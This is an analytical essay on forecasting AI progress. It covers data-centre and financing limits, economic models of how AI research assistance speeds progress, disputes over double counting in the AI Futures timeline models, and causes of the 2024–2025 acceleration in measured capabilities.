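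Power and buildings seem unlikely to stop growth in 2027. The investor Brad Gerstner guessed that companies would complete only about 25 gigawatts of data centres that year. Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026), in *Datacenters 2027*, count more than 24 gigawatts already in advanced construction at just 40 of the sites they track, and they expect roughly twice Gerstner's figure in total. They think chips could run short instead. A chip shortage would take longer to fix, because Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a large data centre takes one to three years to build and a new cutting-edge chip factory takes four to five.

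Money is also available for now. In November 2025, when Anthropic's annualized revenue was below $9 billion, it announced plans to invest $50 billion in computing infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind that expansion. Most of it pays for Google's AI chips, which a separate company buys and leases to Anthropic. The chip company Broadcom agreed to cover much of the lenders' losses on $30 billion of this debt if Anthropic stops paying. Investors lent another $4.5 billion without that protection, at a higher interest rate. Revenue is growing quickly too, and *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in a year.

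The outlook for 2028 is weaker. JPMorgan expects AI capital spending to nearly double to $1.4 trillion in 2027, then slow sharply or flatten by early 2028, according to 文's (2026) survey of bank forecasts, *算力狂欢的“倒计时”，投行测算AI资本开支拐点渐近*. Morgan Stanley expects cloud companies' spending to grow by only 12% in 2028, and Capital Economics expects AI investment to fall by about 10%. These forecasts are uncertain even a year ahead. For 2027, Goldman Sachs predicts that the largest cloud companies will raise spending by 50%, while UBS predicted 25% in July, according to Read's *Among AI crowd, some investors position for slower hyperscaler spending growth*. Those companies also have less room to pay for growth out of income. In June, their combined capital spending was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

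Even the near-doubling of spending that JPMorgan expects for 2027 would not justify a steeper trend. Chips deliver about 49% more performance per dollar each year, so doubling spending in a year roughly triples new capacity. New capacity grew 2.7-fold in 2025, so spending has to nearly double each year just to sustain that pace.

The table applies the proportional rule to several paths for compute. The last two rows assume that chips keep improving by 49% a year and that AI companies' share of the world's compute stays constant.

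| What happens to compute | Growth per year | Doubling time, if now 7 months | Doubling time, if now 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies keep up their recent growth | 4 times | 7 months | 3.6 months |
| Their share stops rising and world capacity grows at its current pace | 2.5 times | 10.6 months | 5.4 months |
| Spending grows by 12% a year | 1.7 times | 19 months | 9.7 months |
| Spending stays flat | 1.5 times | 24 months | 12.5 months |

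The slowdown would be gradual. If spending went flat, total compute would at first grow faster than the table shows, because each year's purchases would still be large compared with what companies had already installed.

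## If researchers work faster, does progress speed up by the same factor?

AI systems that do research could make up for slower growth in compute, but how much they help depends on how much progress speeds up when researchers work faster. In an old argument about computer chips, progress speeds up by the same factor as the researchers. Suppose chips double in speed every two years with human designers, and AI systems running on those chips then take over the design work. The first doubling takes two years and leaves the designers running twice as fast, so the next takes one year, then six months, then three months. The doubling times add up to four years, at which point chip speed becomes infinite.

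Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, put the argument this way in 1996. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, quotes that version and credits an earlier one to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, reasoned from the number of researchers instead of their speed. Computing costs were halving about every four years, and Solomonoff assumed that this rate was proportional to the size of the computer science community. Once there were as many artificial researchers as human ones, costs would halve every two years. Cheaper computing would then buy more artificial researchers, and if $10 million a year were spent on it, their number would become infinite after about 11 years. Solomonoff added that such infinities usually mean the equations no longer apply.

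The weak point is the two years, because chipmakers spent part of that time building factories and running tests, work that faster designers can't shorten much. Suppose this work takes 6 of the 24 months.

| Doubling | Months, if everything speeds up | Months, if 6 months stay fixed |
|---|---|---|
| First | 24 | 24 |
| Second | 12 | 15 |
| Third | 6 | 10.5 |
| Fourth | 3 | 8.25 |
| Limit | 0 | 6 |

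At 48 months, when the number of doublings in the old argument reaches infinity, these chips haven't quite finished their third. Later doublings take a little over six months each, so progress ends up nearly four times as fast as before and stays exponential.

The two-year trend already includes the factories, but a forecaster who speeds up the designers has to separate the design time from the rest.

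Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, accepts much of this reply and no longer expects faster chips to play a large role, partly because new chip factories take so long to build. But Yudkowsky thinks it is also a mistake to extend the old trend unchanged. The pace of chip improvement depends on what engineers do, so much faster engineers should beat the old trend, even if not by their full speed-up.

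### Amdahl's law

The general rule is Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time that can be shortened, and s is how many times faster that part gets done. In the chip example, p is 0.75. If designers work twice as fast, the overall speed-up is 1.6 (24 months divided by 15). If they work ten times as fast, it is 3.1, and however fast they work, it can't exceed 4.

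The share p varies greatly between fields. Yudkowsky suggests that theoretical mathematics depends almost entirely on thinking speed, whereas astronomers who thought twice as fast might gain little because they would still have to wait for telescope time. If a laboratory closes at night so that its staff can sleep, its equipment is probably not the main limit. AI research is closer to astronomy, because researchers at the leading companies compete for scarce chips.

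Amdahl's law assumes that the work that isn't sped up takes as long as before, which may be too pessimistic. If instruments are the bottleneck, companies have more reason to invest in better ones, although building them takes time. Researchers who can't run more experiments can also plan each one more carefully or test ideas on smaller models. To allow for this, economists use formulas in which one input can partly replace another.

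### Cobb-Douglas and CES

The simplest such formula is called Cobb-Douglas:

progress = labour^a × compute^(1−a)

Labour here means research work by people or AI systems, and compute means the compute used for experiments. Doubling both doubles the rate of progress. Doubling labour alone multiplies the rate by 2^a, however much labour there already is, so adding labour can raise the rate without limit.

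A more general formula has a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES:

progress = (a × labour^ρ + (1−a) × compute^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

The elasticity, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that minimizes its costs will use about σ% more compute per worker. Labour and compute are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. If they are complements, adding labour without adding compute eventually achieves almost nothing. At σ = 1 the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas, and at σ = 0.5 it has the same form as Amdahl's law, with a in place of p.

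The table shows how much progress speeds up when labour increases and compute stays fixed, with both inputs given equal weight (a = 0.5).

| σ | Labour × 2 | Labour × 10 | Labour × 100 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 1.41 | 3.2 | 10 | none |
| 0.83 | 1.40 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 0.71 | 1.38 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 (Amdahl's law) | 1.33 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |

The choice of formula hardly matters when labour doubles, but the formulas' results differ by a factor of five when labour grows a hundredfold. The value of σ therefore matters much more for predicting what happens once AI systems do most of the research than for estimating the effect of today's AI tools.

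### Greenblatt's estimate

Ryan Greenblatt offers a rough formula in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (Redwood Research is a nonprofit that works on AI safety, and Mythos is a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026):

speed-up of algorithmic progress = (labour speed-up)^0.55 × (increase in experiment compute)^0.45

The labour speed-up here means the factor by which everyone at a company would have to work faster, without any AI, to be as productive as they are with it. If employees worked four times as fast and compute stayed the same, algorithmic progress would be about 2.15 times as fast.

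Overall progress speeds up less because part of it comes from larger training runs. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of progress to algorithms and one third to training compute, so a fourfold labour speed-up gives

2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3 ≈ 1.75

By the same formula, doubling overall progress takes a labour speed-up of about 5.3. But Anthropic, whose staff had reported a fourfold gain in productivity, estimated that doubling progress would take roughly ten times that gain. With Greenblatt's other assumptions, this would mean a labour exponent of only about 0.25.

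The exponents are estimates based on judgement, and Greenblatt also considers 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible for labour. With these values, a fourfold labour speed-up would make overall progress 2.1 or 1.3 times as fast, respectively.

Greenblatt also doubted that the labour speed-up was fourfold, and guessed it was about 1.55 times. *My picture of the present in AI*, written just before the Mythos announcement, put the speed-up at 1.6 times for engineering and 1.15 to 1.2 times for overall progress. People who compare how long their current tasks take with and without AI may get speed-ups of 3 to 20 times. These figures overstate the gain because people now choose more tasks that AI is good at, including some they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with.

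### From eight times the code to faster progress

In mid-2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged in May. Anthropic warned that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

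In a July 2026 note, METR's Thomas Kwa estimated the labour speed-up that this figure implies. Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding, and that AI helped with nothing else. If coding and other work combine as in a Cobb-Douglas formula, researcher output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. The result depends heavily on the assumed share of time, and would be 1.9 if coding had taken 30% of the time and 4.3 if it had taken 70%.

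The degree of substitution between coding and other work has surprisingly little effect on total output. If the two are complements (σ = 0.5), researchers would have moved most of their time to other work, so they would have to code 23 times as fast to produce eight times the code. If they are substitutes (σ = 2), researchers would now spend 83% of their time coding and would need to code only 4.8 times as fast. Total output rises 2.75-fold in the first case and 2.91-fold in the second. Kwa could also rule out the strictest bottleneck, in which every piece of code needs a fixed amount of other work, because researchers could then have at most doubled their code.

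Kwa then applied Greenblatt's exponents, which turn 2.83 into a speed-up of 1.77 for algorithmic progress alone. Including training compute with Greenblatt's weights lowers the overall speed-up to about 1.5.

| Quantity | Factor | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Code per engineer | 8 | Anthropic's count of merged lines |
| Labour speed-up | 2.8 | Coding took half the time, and AI helps with nothing else |
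| Algorithmic progress | 1.8 | Experiment compute is fixed, and labour's exponent is 0.55 |
| Overall progress | 1.5 | Algorithms account for two thirds of progress |

These factors compare research with AI help to research without it, so a forecaster can't simply multiply the existing trend by them when the trend already includes some of that help.

The eightfold figure may itself be too high. In a METR trial from early 2025, ten developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as long for the same function, the real increase is about 4.4-fold. Kwa also considered the possibility that AI speeds up routine code more than important code. This lowers the original estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7, and correcting for the extra length as well lowers it to between 1.8 and 2.1.

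Researchers also produce code they would never have written by hand, such as a tool that draws a diagram of a project's tasks. Kwa guesses that some of this code is worth only 5% to 20% as much as ordinary code. People may also spend more time coding than is useful, because AI has made it more fun.

Kwa still thinks a labour speed-up below two is unlikely, and gives a central estimate of 2.5. Code per person at Anthropic rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in early 2026. AI was already writing most of the code by then, so a switch to wordier code probably doesn't explain the jump. AI help with other work would also raise the estimate, from 2.8 to 3.2 if it made that work 1.3 times as productive. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's modelling assumptions and conclusion. Without data on how Anthropic's researchers spend their time, the labour speed-up remains very uncertain.

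### How strongly does compute limit research?

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker assume in their main time-horizon model that extra researchers achieve nothing without more compute to test ideas. Epoch AI argued for a milder limit, using a σ of 0.7 from a study of American manufacturing. According to Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), that value would cap algorithmic progress at about six times its current pace.

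Forethought doubts that factory studies are a good guide to AI research. The studies measure the effect of adding workers, not of making workers smarter or faster, and they cover only roughly twofold changes in the ratio of labour to capital. More efficient algorithms also let researchers run more experiments on the same chips. Forethought considers a ceiling below ten implausible and thinks σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1, which would put the ceiling at 32 or higher.

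In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They tested how compute per employee changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. It rose enough to give an estimate of 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes.

They then replaced compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. Those models grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though compute became cheaper. This version gave a σ of −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would make experiments and labour perfect complements.

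Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute. The second version therefore assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that this could make it badly wrong. In the first version, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculated the price of compute differently, which put it just below 1, the threshold between substitutes and complements. *Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process* responds to such unstable results by considering alternatives to CES formulas.

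Forethought argues that near-frontier experiments can't be a strict bottleneck. Over the past decade, training runs grew faster than the supply of compute, so the world could run fewer and fewer of these experiments, yet algorithmic progress didn't slow. This is good evidence that researchers and compute aren't perfect complements, but weaker evidence that compute hardly matters, because companies were also hiring many more researchers, whose work could have made up for a growing shortage of experiments.

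Nathan Lambert raises a different objection in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, a 2025 critique of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automation speeds up AI research a hundredfold or more. He argues that AI is good at improving narrow measures such as a model's loss, but that much of research consists of exploring data, building intuitions and betting on uncertain ideas. He also expects companies to be reluctant to give scarce compute to AI systems doing research.

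A commenter points out that *AI 2027* already assumes only a fivefold speed-up from automating engineering, and that larger speed-ups require AI systems that match the best human researchers at everything. The commenter expects about a threefold speed-up from engineering alone. If AI researchers did make rapid progress, their improvements would save more compute than their research used, so companies would have a strong reason to supply that compute.

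Lambert's point about judgement is a second bottleneck, separate from compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives a formula for it. If AI can do a share α of research tasks, and AI labour is unlimited, research output can rise by at most

(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

σ measures how well research tasks substitute for one another. If they don't substitute at all (σ = 0), the formula matches Amdahl's law, which limits the speedup to 2x when AI can do half the tasks and 10x when it can do 90%. With Tadepalli's main value of σ = 0.61, the limits are about 6x and 370x. The model leaves out experiment compute, so a shortage of chips could keep the speedup well below these limits.

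Anthropic reports that its models still lag furthest behind people in choosing goals, but they are improving. In 129 research sessions where a person had taken a wrong turn, Mythos Preview suggested a better next step 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. Because Anthropic picked moments when people did badly, these figures don't show that the models have better judgement than researchers.

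### Running more research in parallel

The calculations so far treat a labour speed-up as people working faster. AI can also add labour by running many copies at once, which usually helps less because two teams may have the same idea and some steps can't start until others finish. Yudkowsky notes that Intel didn't hire twice as many researchers to produce new chips twice as fast.

In growth models such as the one for time horizons, this loss makes λ, the exponent on research effort, less than 1. If λ is 0.5, doubling research effort makes progress only 1.4 times as fast. In Solomonoff's example, where costs take four years to halve, adding as many artificial researchers as there are human ones would then shorten that time to 2.8 years, not two. Whitfill and Wu and Tadepalli all include λ in their models, but none estimates it separately.

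Solomonoff suspected that artificial researchers might avoid the problem. People share ideas slowly, through speech and writing, while the parts of one large machine could exchange all their information. Doubling the machine's size might then more than double its output. But this is speculation, and better communication would not help with steps that have to happen in order.

The loss can change a forecast considerably. Suppose AI gives a company ten times as much research labour. If this is equivalent to everyone working ten times as fast, Greenblatt's formula gives a 2.7-fold speed-up in overall progress. If the extra labour all comes from parallel copies and λ = 0.5, it is equivalent to everyone working only 3.2 times as fast, and the speed-up is 1.6-fold. Forecasters therefore can't infer much about the pace of progress from the number of AI agents unless they also know how fast each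 one works and how much of their work overlaps.

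## Is it double counting to add AI's help with research to the trend?

This dispute began in the comments when METR posted *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* on the forum LessWrong in March 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, an author of *AI 2027*, argued that the time horizon would grow faster than exponentially, and mentioned that AI systems would also start to speed up AI research. Another commenter objected that this was double counting, because engineers had already been getting more and more help from AI assistants for some time. The reply was that this help had so far sped up progress by only a few percent, too little to show in the data, but that the effect could become large.

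The objection can apply even if AI's help has been growing. The objector's default assumption was that programmers' productivity had been growing exponentially for about two years, and that the trend would have been slower without that growth. If so, anyone who extends the trend is already assuming that AI's help will keep growing.

The reply relies on the fact that something can grow exponentially and still be too small to notice. Suppose AI adds 1% to the rate of progress, and this addition doubles every six months. After two years the addition is 16%, which is hard to see in a noisy trend. After four years it is 256%, so progress is about three times as fast as it was at two years. A line fitted to the first two years includes almost none of this speedup.

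The disagreement is therefore about how much AI was already helping. The objector knew engineers who reported working more than three times as fast, while another commenter, who programmed most days, estimated their own speedup at about 1.5 times. One participant guessed that even a threefold gain in coding would speed up algorithmic progress by only about 30%, and another pointed out that half of all progress came from compute. Together, these figures imply that overall progress was about 15% faster, so a doubling time of seven months would have been about eight months without AI.

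The reply was probably right about the trend up to early 2025. It is much weaker now, because METR attributed most of the recent 1.9-fold speed-up at Anthropic to AI. If slightly more than half of the added speed came from AI, today's progress speed-up is about 1.5-fold.

### The ratio rule

The arithmetic is simple once a forecaster has estimates of the speed-up now and later:

future rate = today's rate × (future speed-up / present speed-up)

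Suppose AI makes progress 1.5 times as fast today as it would be without AI, and will make it 3 times as fast in 2028. The rate of progress would then double, so a time horizon that now doubles every 3.6 months would double every 1.8 months. Multiplying today's rate by three gives 1.2 months, but this counts the 1.5 speed-up twice because today's rate already includes it. Leaving the trend unchanged gives 3.6 months, which is right only if AI's help stops growing. Both figures have to be speed-ups in progress, because speed-ups in labour are usually much larger.

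The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, reported in a 2026 update that its forecasting model had contained a version of this mistake. The model treated today's rate of progress as the rate people would achieve without AI. Suppose effective compute would double 3 times a year without AI but doubles 3.6 times with it, and the time horizon doubles 3 times a year. Each doubling of the horizon then takes 1.2 doublings of effective compute. A model that leaves out AI's help puts the figure at only one. When the same model simulates the future with AI's help, it predicts 3.6 doublings of the horizon a year, 20% more than the data show. The group has since corrected the error, which had little effect when AI's help was small.

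The present speed-up also can't be interpreted without a past speed-up to compare it with. The pseudonymous physicist titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (2025), made this point about the group's earlier model, which set the speed-up at about 1.1 in 2025. Running the equation backwards gave about 0.6 for 2022, which would mean that AI tools were slowing researchers down. The equation therefore made AI's help grow much too fast.

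The authors replied that this was a bug. They had meant to interpolate only the part of the speed-up above 1. One of them expected a speed-up of 8.5 from a superhuman coder. Halfway between 1.1 and 8.5, the faulty method gave a speed-up of 3.1, while the intended method gives 1.9. Fixing the bug made the forecast date about nine months later.

### Matching the speed-up to the trend

The ratio rule works only if the speed-up you divide by and the rate you multiply come from the same period. A line fitted to many years gives the average rate over those years, which is lower than today's if progress has sped up. Suppose AI sped up research by a factor of 1.1 on average over the whole period and does so by 1.5 today. To forecast progress with a speed-up of 3, you would multiply the long-run rate by 2.7 (3 divided by 1.1) or today's rate by 2 (3 divided by 1.5). Both give 3 times the rate without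 AI. Multiplying the long-run rate by 2 would give only 2.2 times the rate without AI, and multiplying today's rate by 2.7 would give 4.1 times.

The meaning of a "threefold acceleration" also depends on the baseline. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting competitions) how likely it was that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median answer was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters. But time horizons now grow about 1.9 times as fast as they did from 2019 to 2025. If effective compute has sped up by the same factor, reaching the survey's threshold takes only a further 1.6-fold speed-up.

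### Help that hides behind a straight line

A steady trend can hide a large change in AI's contribution. Suppose research problems get harder, so that people working without AI would make 20% less progress each year than the year before. If AI's help grows by 25% a year, the two effects cancel out and the trend line stays straight. A forecaster who extends the line is then assuming that AI's help will keep growing by 25% a year. If it stops growing, progress slows by 20% a year.

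The simple ratio rule also fails in this case. Over three years, the speed-up might grow from 1.5 to 3, which would double the rate of progress under the rule. But the rate without AI has fallen to 51% of its old level, so progress is only 2% faster. The forecaster also has to multiply by the ratio of the new rate without AI to the old one, which here is 0.51.

AI probably did little to sustain the early part of METR's trend, because it automated so little research before 2025. Growth in compute and staff could have made up for problems getting harder in those years, as growth in research staff did for Moore's law. AI's contribution matters more for the recent trend, and nobody knows how much of that contribution is now needed just to keep the trend from slowing.

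### How the AI Futures model adds the help

The group's newer model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), forecasts the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI system that could replace a leading company's entire coding staff. The model first converts METR's trend over time into a relation between time horizon and effective compute. It then extends that relation to the time horizon the forecaster thinks an Automated Coder needs, which gives the effective compute required.

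A separate part of the model estimates when effective compute will reach that level. As effective compute grows, AI systems automate a larger share of coding tasks and researchers can run experiments faster, though a limited supply of experiment compute restricts the gain. When the model came out in December 2025, the median estimate of the horizon's doubling time was 5.5 months. With one author's median settings, AI made software research only 1.1 times as fast, so nearly all of AI's help in the forecast was still to come.

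The newer model also corrects an error about how long the benefit lasts. Improvements get harder to find, but in the *AI 2027* version, if AI doubled the speed of research, software would improve twice as fast forever. In the equation that Whitfill and colleagues use, the growth rate of software efficiency is proportional to effort^λ / efficiency^β. If effort doubles once and then grows as before, software improves faster for a while, but researchers use up the easier ideas sooner, so the growth rate falls back to its old level. With the value of 0.95 for λ/β that Whitfill and colleagues cite, efficiency ends up about 1.9 times as high as it would have been. The growth rate stays higher only if AI's help keeps growing.

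With the median settings of Eli Lifland, another of the authors, the old model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027, and the new one predicts December 2031. About two of the five years between them come from a smaller effect of AI's help, including the diminishing returns. Another year comes from adding experiment compute, and the rest comes from slower projected growth in compute and staff and from other revised estimates.

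AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved the forecasts earlier again. It shortened the doubling time to 4 months for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo also cut the 80%-reliability time horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one. Kokotajlo's median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. A shorter doubling time may reflect more help from AI, so a forecaster who makes this update also has to check whether to raise their estimate of the present speed-up.

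In its later update, the AI Futures Project gave the most weight to a different trend, how much AI speeds up coding. Kokotajlo put the speed-up at 2 and assumed that the part above 1 doubles every five months. Reaching 20, the level Kokotajlo expects of an Automated Coder, then takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. This method tracks AI's help directly, so it doesn't require guessing how much of that help the time-horizon trend already includes. But the data are poor. In surveys of Anthropic employees, the estimated speed-up rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies that the part above 1 doubled about every two months, and people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

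### Does each doubling get easier?

The model has a second source of faster growth, unrelated to AI doing research. Each doubling of the time horizon may take less effective compute than the one before, which the model represents with a factor d. If effective compute grows steadily and the first doubling takes T months, the next takes d × T months, then d² × T, and so on. When d is 1, growth is exponential. When d is below 1, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into T/(1−d) months.

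The table uses a first doubling of 5.5 months and compares exponential growth to growth with a d of 0.92, the median estimate in the new model.

| Starting from a horizon of one hour | d = 1 | d = 0.92 |
|---|---|---|
| 32 hours (5 doublings) | 28 months | 23 months |
| About 6 working months (10 doublings) | 55 months | 39 months |
| About 500 working years (20 doublings) | 110 months | 56 months |
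| Infinite | never | 69 months |

Kokotajlo gave two arguments for this in the LessWrong thread. First, it would be strange if an AI system that could reliably do ten-year tasks needed four more doublings to do 160-year tasks. A system at least as good as people at tasks of any length has an infinite horizon, which exponential growth never reaches. Second, going from one-day to ten-day tasks requires few new skills, whereas going from six-minute to one-hour tasks may require many.

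The first argument depends on the definition of the time horizon. METR measures whether a model succeeds, not whether it does better than people, and people often fail at very long tasks. A model that succeeds at half of all ten-year tasks might already outperform every human and still have a finite horizon. Another commenter pointed out that the argument may not justify an earlier date. If an exponential can never reach human-level AI, someone who expected it to has learned that the goal is further away, not that progress will be faster. The argument about skills is better evidence for easier doublings, but it includes no estimate of how much easier each one gets. METR's Thomas Kwa said in the thread that choosing between a 10% and a 20% reduction per doubling would depend heavily on prior beliefs.

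The earlier model set the reduction at 10%. titotal objected that the model gave no uncertainty range for such an influential number and had little evidence for it. Two faster-than-exponential curves fitted METR's 11 data points almost equally well, but one reached infinity by 2030 while the other gave a horizon of a few months. titotal also noticed that the model added AI's help to every curve, so even its "exponential" version grew faster than exponentially over time.

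The authors conceded that their thinking had been underdeveloped, but they now believe they gave easier doublings too little weight. They avoid a potential double count by relying mainly on the conceptual arguments. If AI's help has caused some of the recent upturn in the time-horizon trend, a forecaster who uses the whole upturn to estimate d and then adds AI's help separately counts that help twice. Kokotajlo leaned against reading the upturn as a sign of easier doublings, because progress on other benchmarks also sped up and the growth of reinforcement learning was a plausible cause.

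The choice of d can matter more than everything else in the forecast. In December 2025, changing d to 1 moved Kokotajlo's date for the Automated Coder from 2029 to 2034. Kwa reports in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026) that varying d alone could move the date from 2028 to 2049.

Kwa's own model leaves out the time horizon and easier doublings. Kwa assumes that AI could do 25% to 50% of research tasks in January 2026 and that software efficiency was then growing fivefold a year, a rate that already includes this help. People do the remaining tasks, so if AI's share rises from 40% to 99%, they can put 60 times as much work into each one. But Kwa also assumes strongly diminishing returns to labour. With an exponent of 0.2, which is within Kwa's range, the 60-fold gain makes research only 2.3 times as productive. The median forecast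 is still 99% automation in 2032, largely because compute keeps growing. So a forecast of rapid automation doesn't depend on easier doublings, although Kwa's parameter values are mostly educated guesses.

### When does the help compound?

AI's help could also create a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up the research that improves it, leading to the software-only singularity that the main model of Whitfill and colleagues rules out. Forethought's condition for this loop to keep accelerating is that each doubling of research effort must produce more than one doubling of software efficiency, so that each round takes less time than the last.

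The condition follows from the equation above. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips, research effort is proportional to software efficiency, so the growth rate is proportional to efficiency^(λ−β). The growth rate rises over time if λ is larger than β, that is, if r = λ/β is above 1. The table assumes that λ is 1 and that the first doubling takes 12 months.

| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
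|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 12 months | 10.4 | 9.1 | 7.9 |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 0.8 | 12 months | 14.3 | 17.0 | 20.2 |

Below Forethought's threshold, the loop can't run away on fixed chips, but it can still make progress much faster if companies keep adding chips. Each improvement in software then leads to a further improvement r times as large, so the total is 1 + r + r² + …, or 1/(1−r), times the first improvement. If r is 0.8, software eventually improves five times as fast as it would if research effort grew only as fast as compute. If r is 0.5, it improves twice as fast.

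The evidence on r comes mostly from past algorithmic progress. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Davidson and Houlden's estimate for Forethought relies mainly on how quickly the compute needed for a given level of AI performance has fallen. They then adjust the estimate upwards because better methods also make models more capable at the same level of compute.

That evidence is weak, because past progress came while compute was growing quickly. If many of the gains depended on scale, as Gundlach and colleagues argue, they would shrink once the number of chips stopped growing. If half the measured progress disappeared, an r of 1.25 would fall to about 0.6. A shortage of experiment compute would lower r further, because more AI researchers would have to share the same chips. The 0.95 that Whitfill and colleagues cite is close to the threshold, but it measures the response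 to experiment compute, which stays fixed in this loop.

The AI Futures model focuses instead on research taste, the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. Better taste gets more out of each experiment, so it can partly make up for scarce chips. The model tests whether, after AI has fully automated research, improvements in taste alone would make each doubling of AI's research speed-up take less time than the last. With the median settings, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last, but in 38% of the simulations the doublings get faster. The estimate of how quickly taste improves rests on indirect evidence, namely how fast AI systems had passed through the human range on other measures.

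In the group's 2026 revisions, Lifland assumed somewhat faster improvement because of early results from a new test of research taste. But the group also added the time needed to train a new model before anyone can benefit from better software, which makes a very fast loop less likely.

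## What made measured progress speed up in 2024 and 2025?

To use the ratio rule, a forecaster has to know how much AI is already helping with research. Much of the evidence comes from two speedups in measured progress, one across the industry in 2024 and one at Anthropic starting in about October 2025. AI's help probably came too late to explain the 2024 speedup. METR attributes most of the Anthropic speedup to AI's help, but other explanations also fit much of the public data.

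### The break in 2024

Epoch AI estimates that the best score on its capabilities index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, and that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% that October. Between those dates, OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. According to a later Epoch AI analysis, the best score has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without this kind of reasoning.

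The estimated speed-up date of April 2024 is five months too early for reasoning models to be the cause, but the fitting method may have produced that date. A line that can bend but not jump has to steepen before a jump in the data to pass through it. OpenAI's best score did jump, rising 7.8 points in the four months between GPT-4o and o1-mini. At six points a year, that gain would have taken well over a year.

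In *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, Epoch AI compared eight curves, ranging from a single straight line to a hyperbola, on each of four measures of capability. The researchers repeatedly fitted each curve to the earlier data and predicted the next six months, adding one data point each time. This guards against choosing a curve that fits the past well but forecasts badly.

Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions on three measures: the index, the logarithm of the time horizon and a set of mathematics benchmarks. The line for reasoning models starts higher and is two to three times as steep. However, several curves that keep getting steeper also predicted well on each measure, so the data can't show whether progress sped up once or is still speeding up.

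The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. A model gets five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, a setting that developers have not targeted in reinforcement learning. The other three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. This suggests that the new training methods caused the acceleration and that progress on other kinds of task may not have sped up as much. But WeirdML V2 has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed an acceleration.

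Epoch AI can't separate the effect of reasoning itself from two other changes in the same few months. Developers were using more compute to answer each question and doing more reinforcement learning. AI help with research is a much less likely cause. Matheus Popst points out in an Alignment Forum comment that the index sped up at least 18 months before AI coding tools gave researchers much help. Based on anecdotes, Popst thinks that help began with models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5.

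Popst also suggests that the faster progress may be temporary, because developers are scaling up compute-intensive methods from a very low base. Suppose reinforcement learning starts at 3% of a company's training compute and grows tenfold a year, while the total grows fourfold. Its share reaches 19% after two years and 47% after three, and would exceed 100% in the fourth. From then on, reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the total, which is 40% slower on a logarithmic scale. A forecaster who extends the steeper line past that point assumes that developers will find another method that uses little compute at first and can be scaled up.

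### What METR found at Anthropic

The second break appears in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems.) METR's staff spent 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, studying Anthropic's internal data. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of algorithmic efficiency, training compute, staff numbers and the company's own surveys. They also interviewed about 15 key employees. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive.

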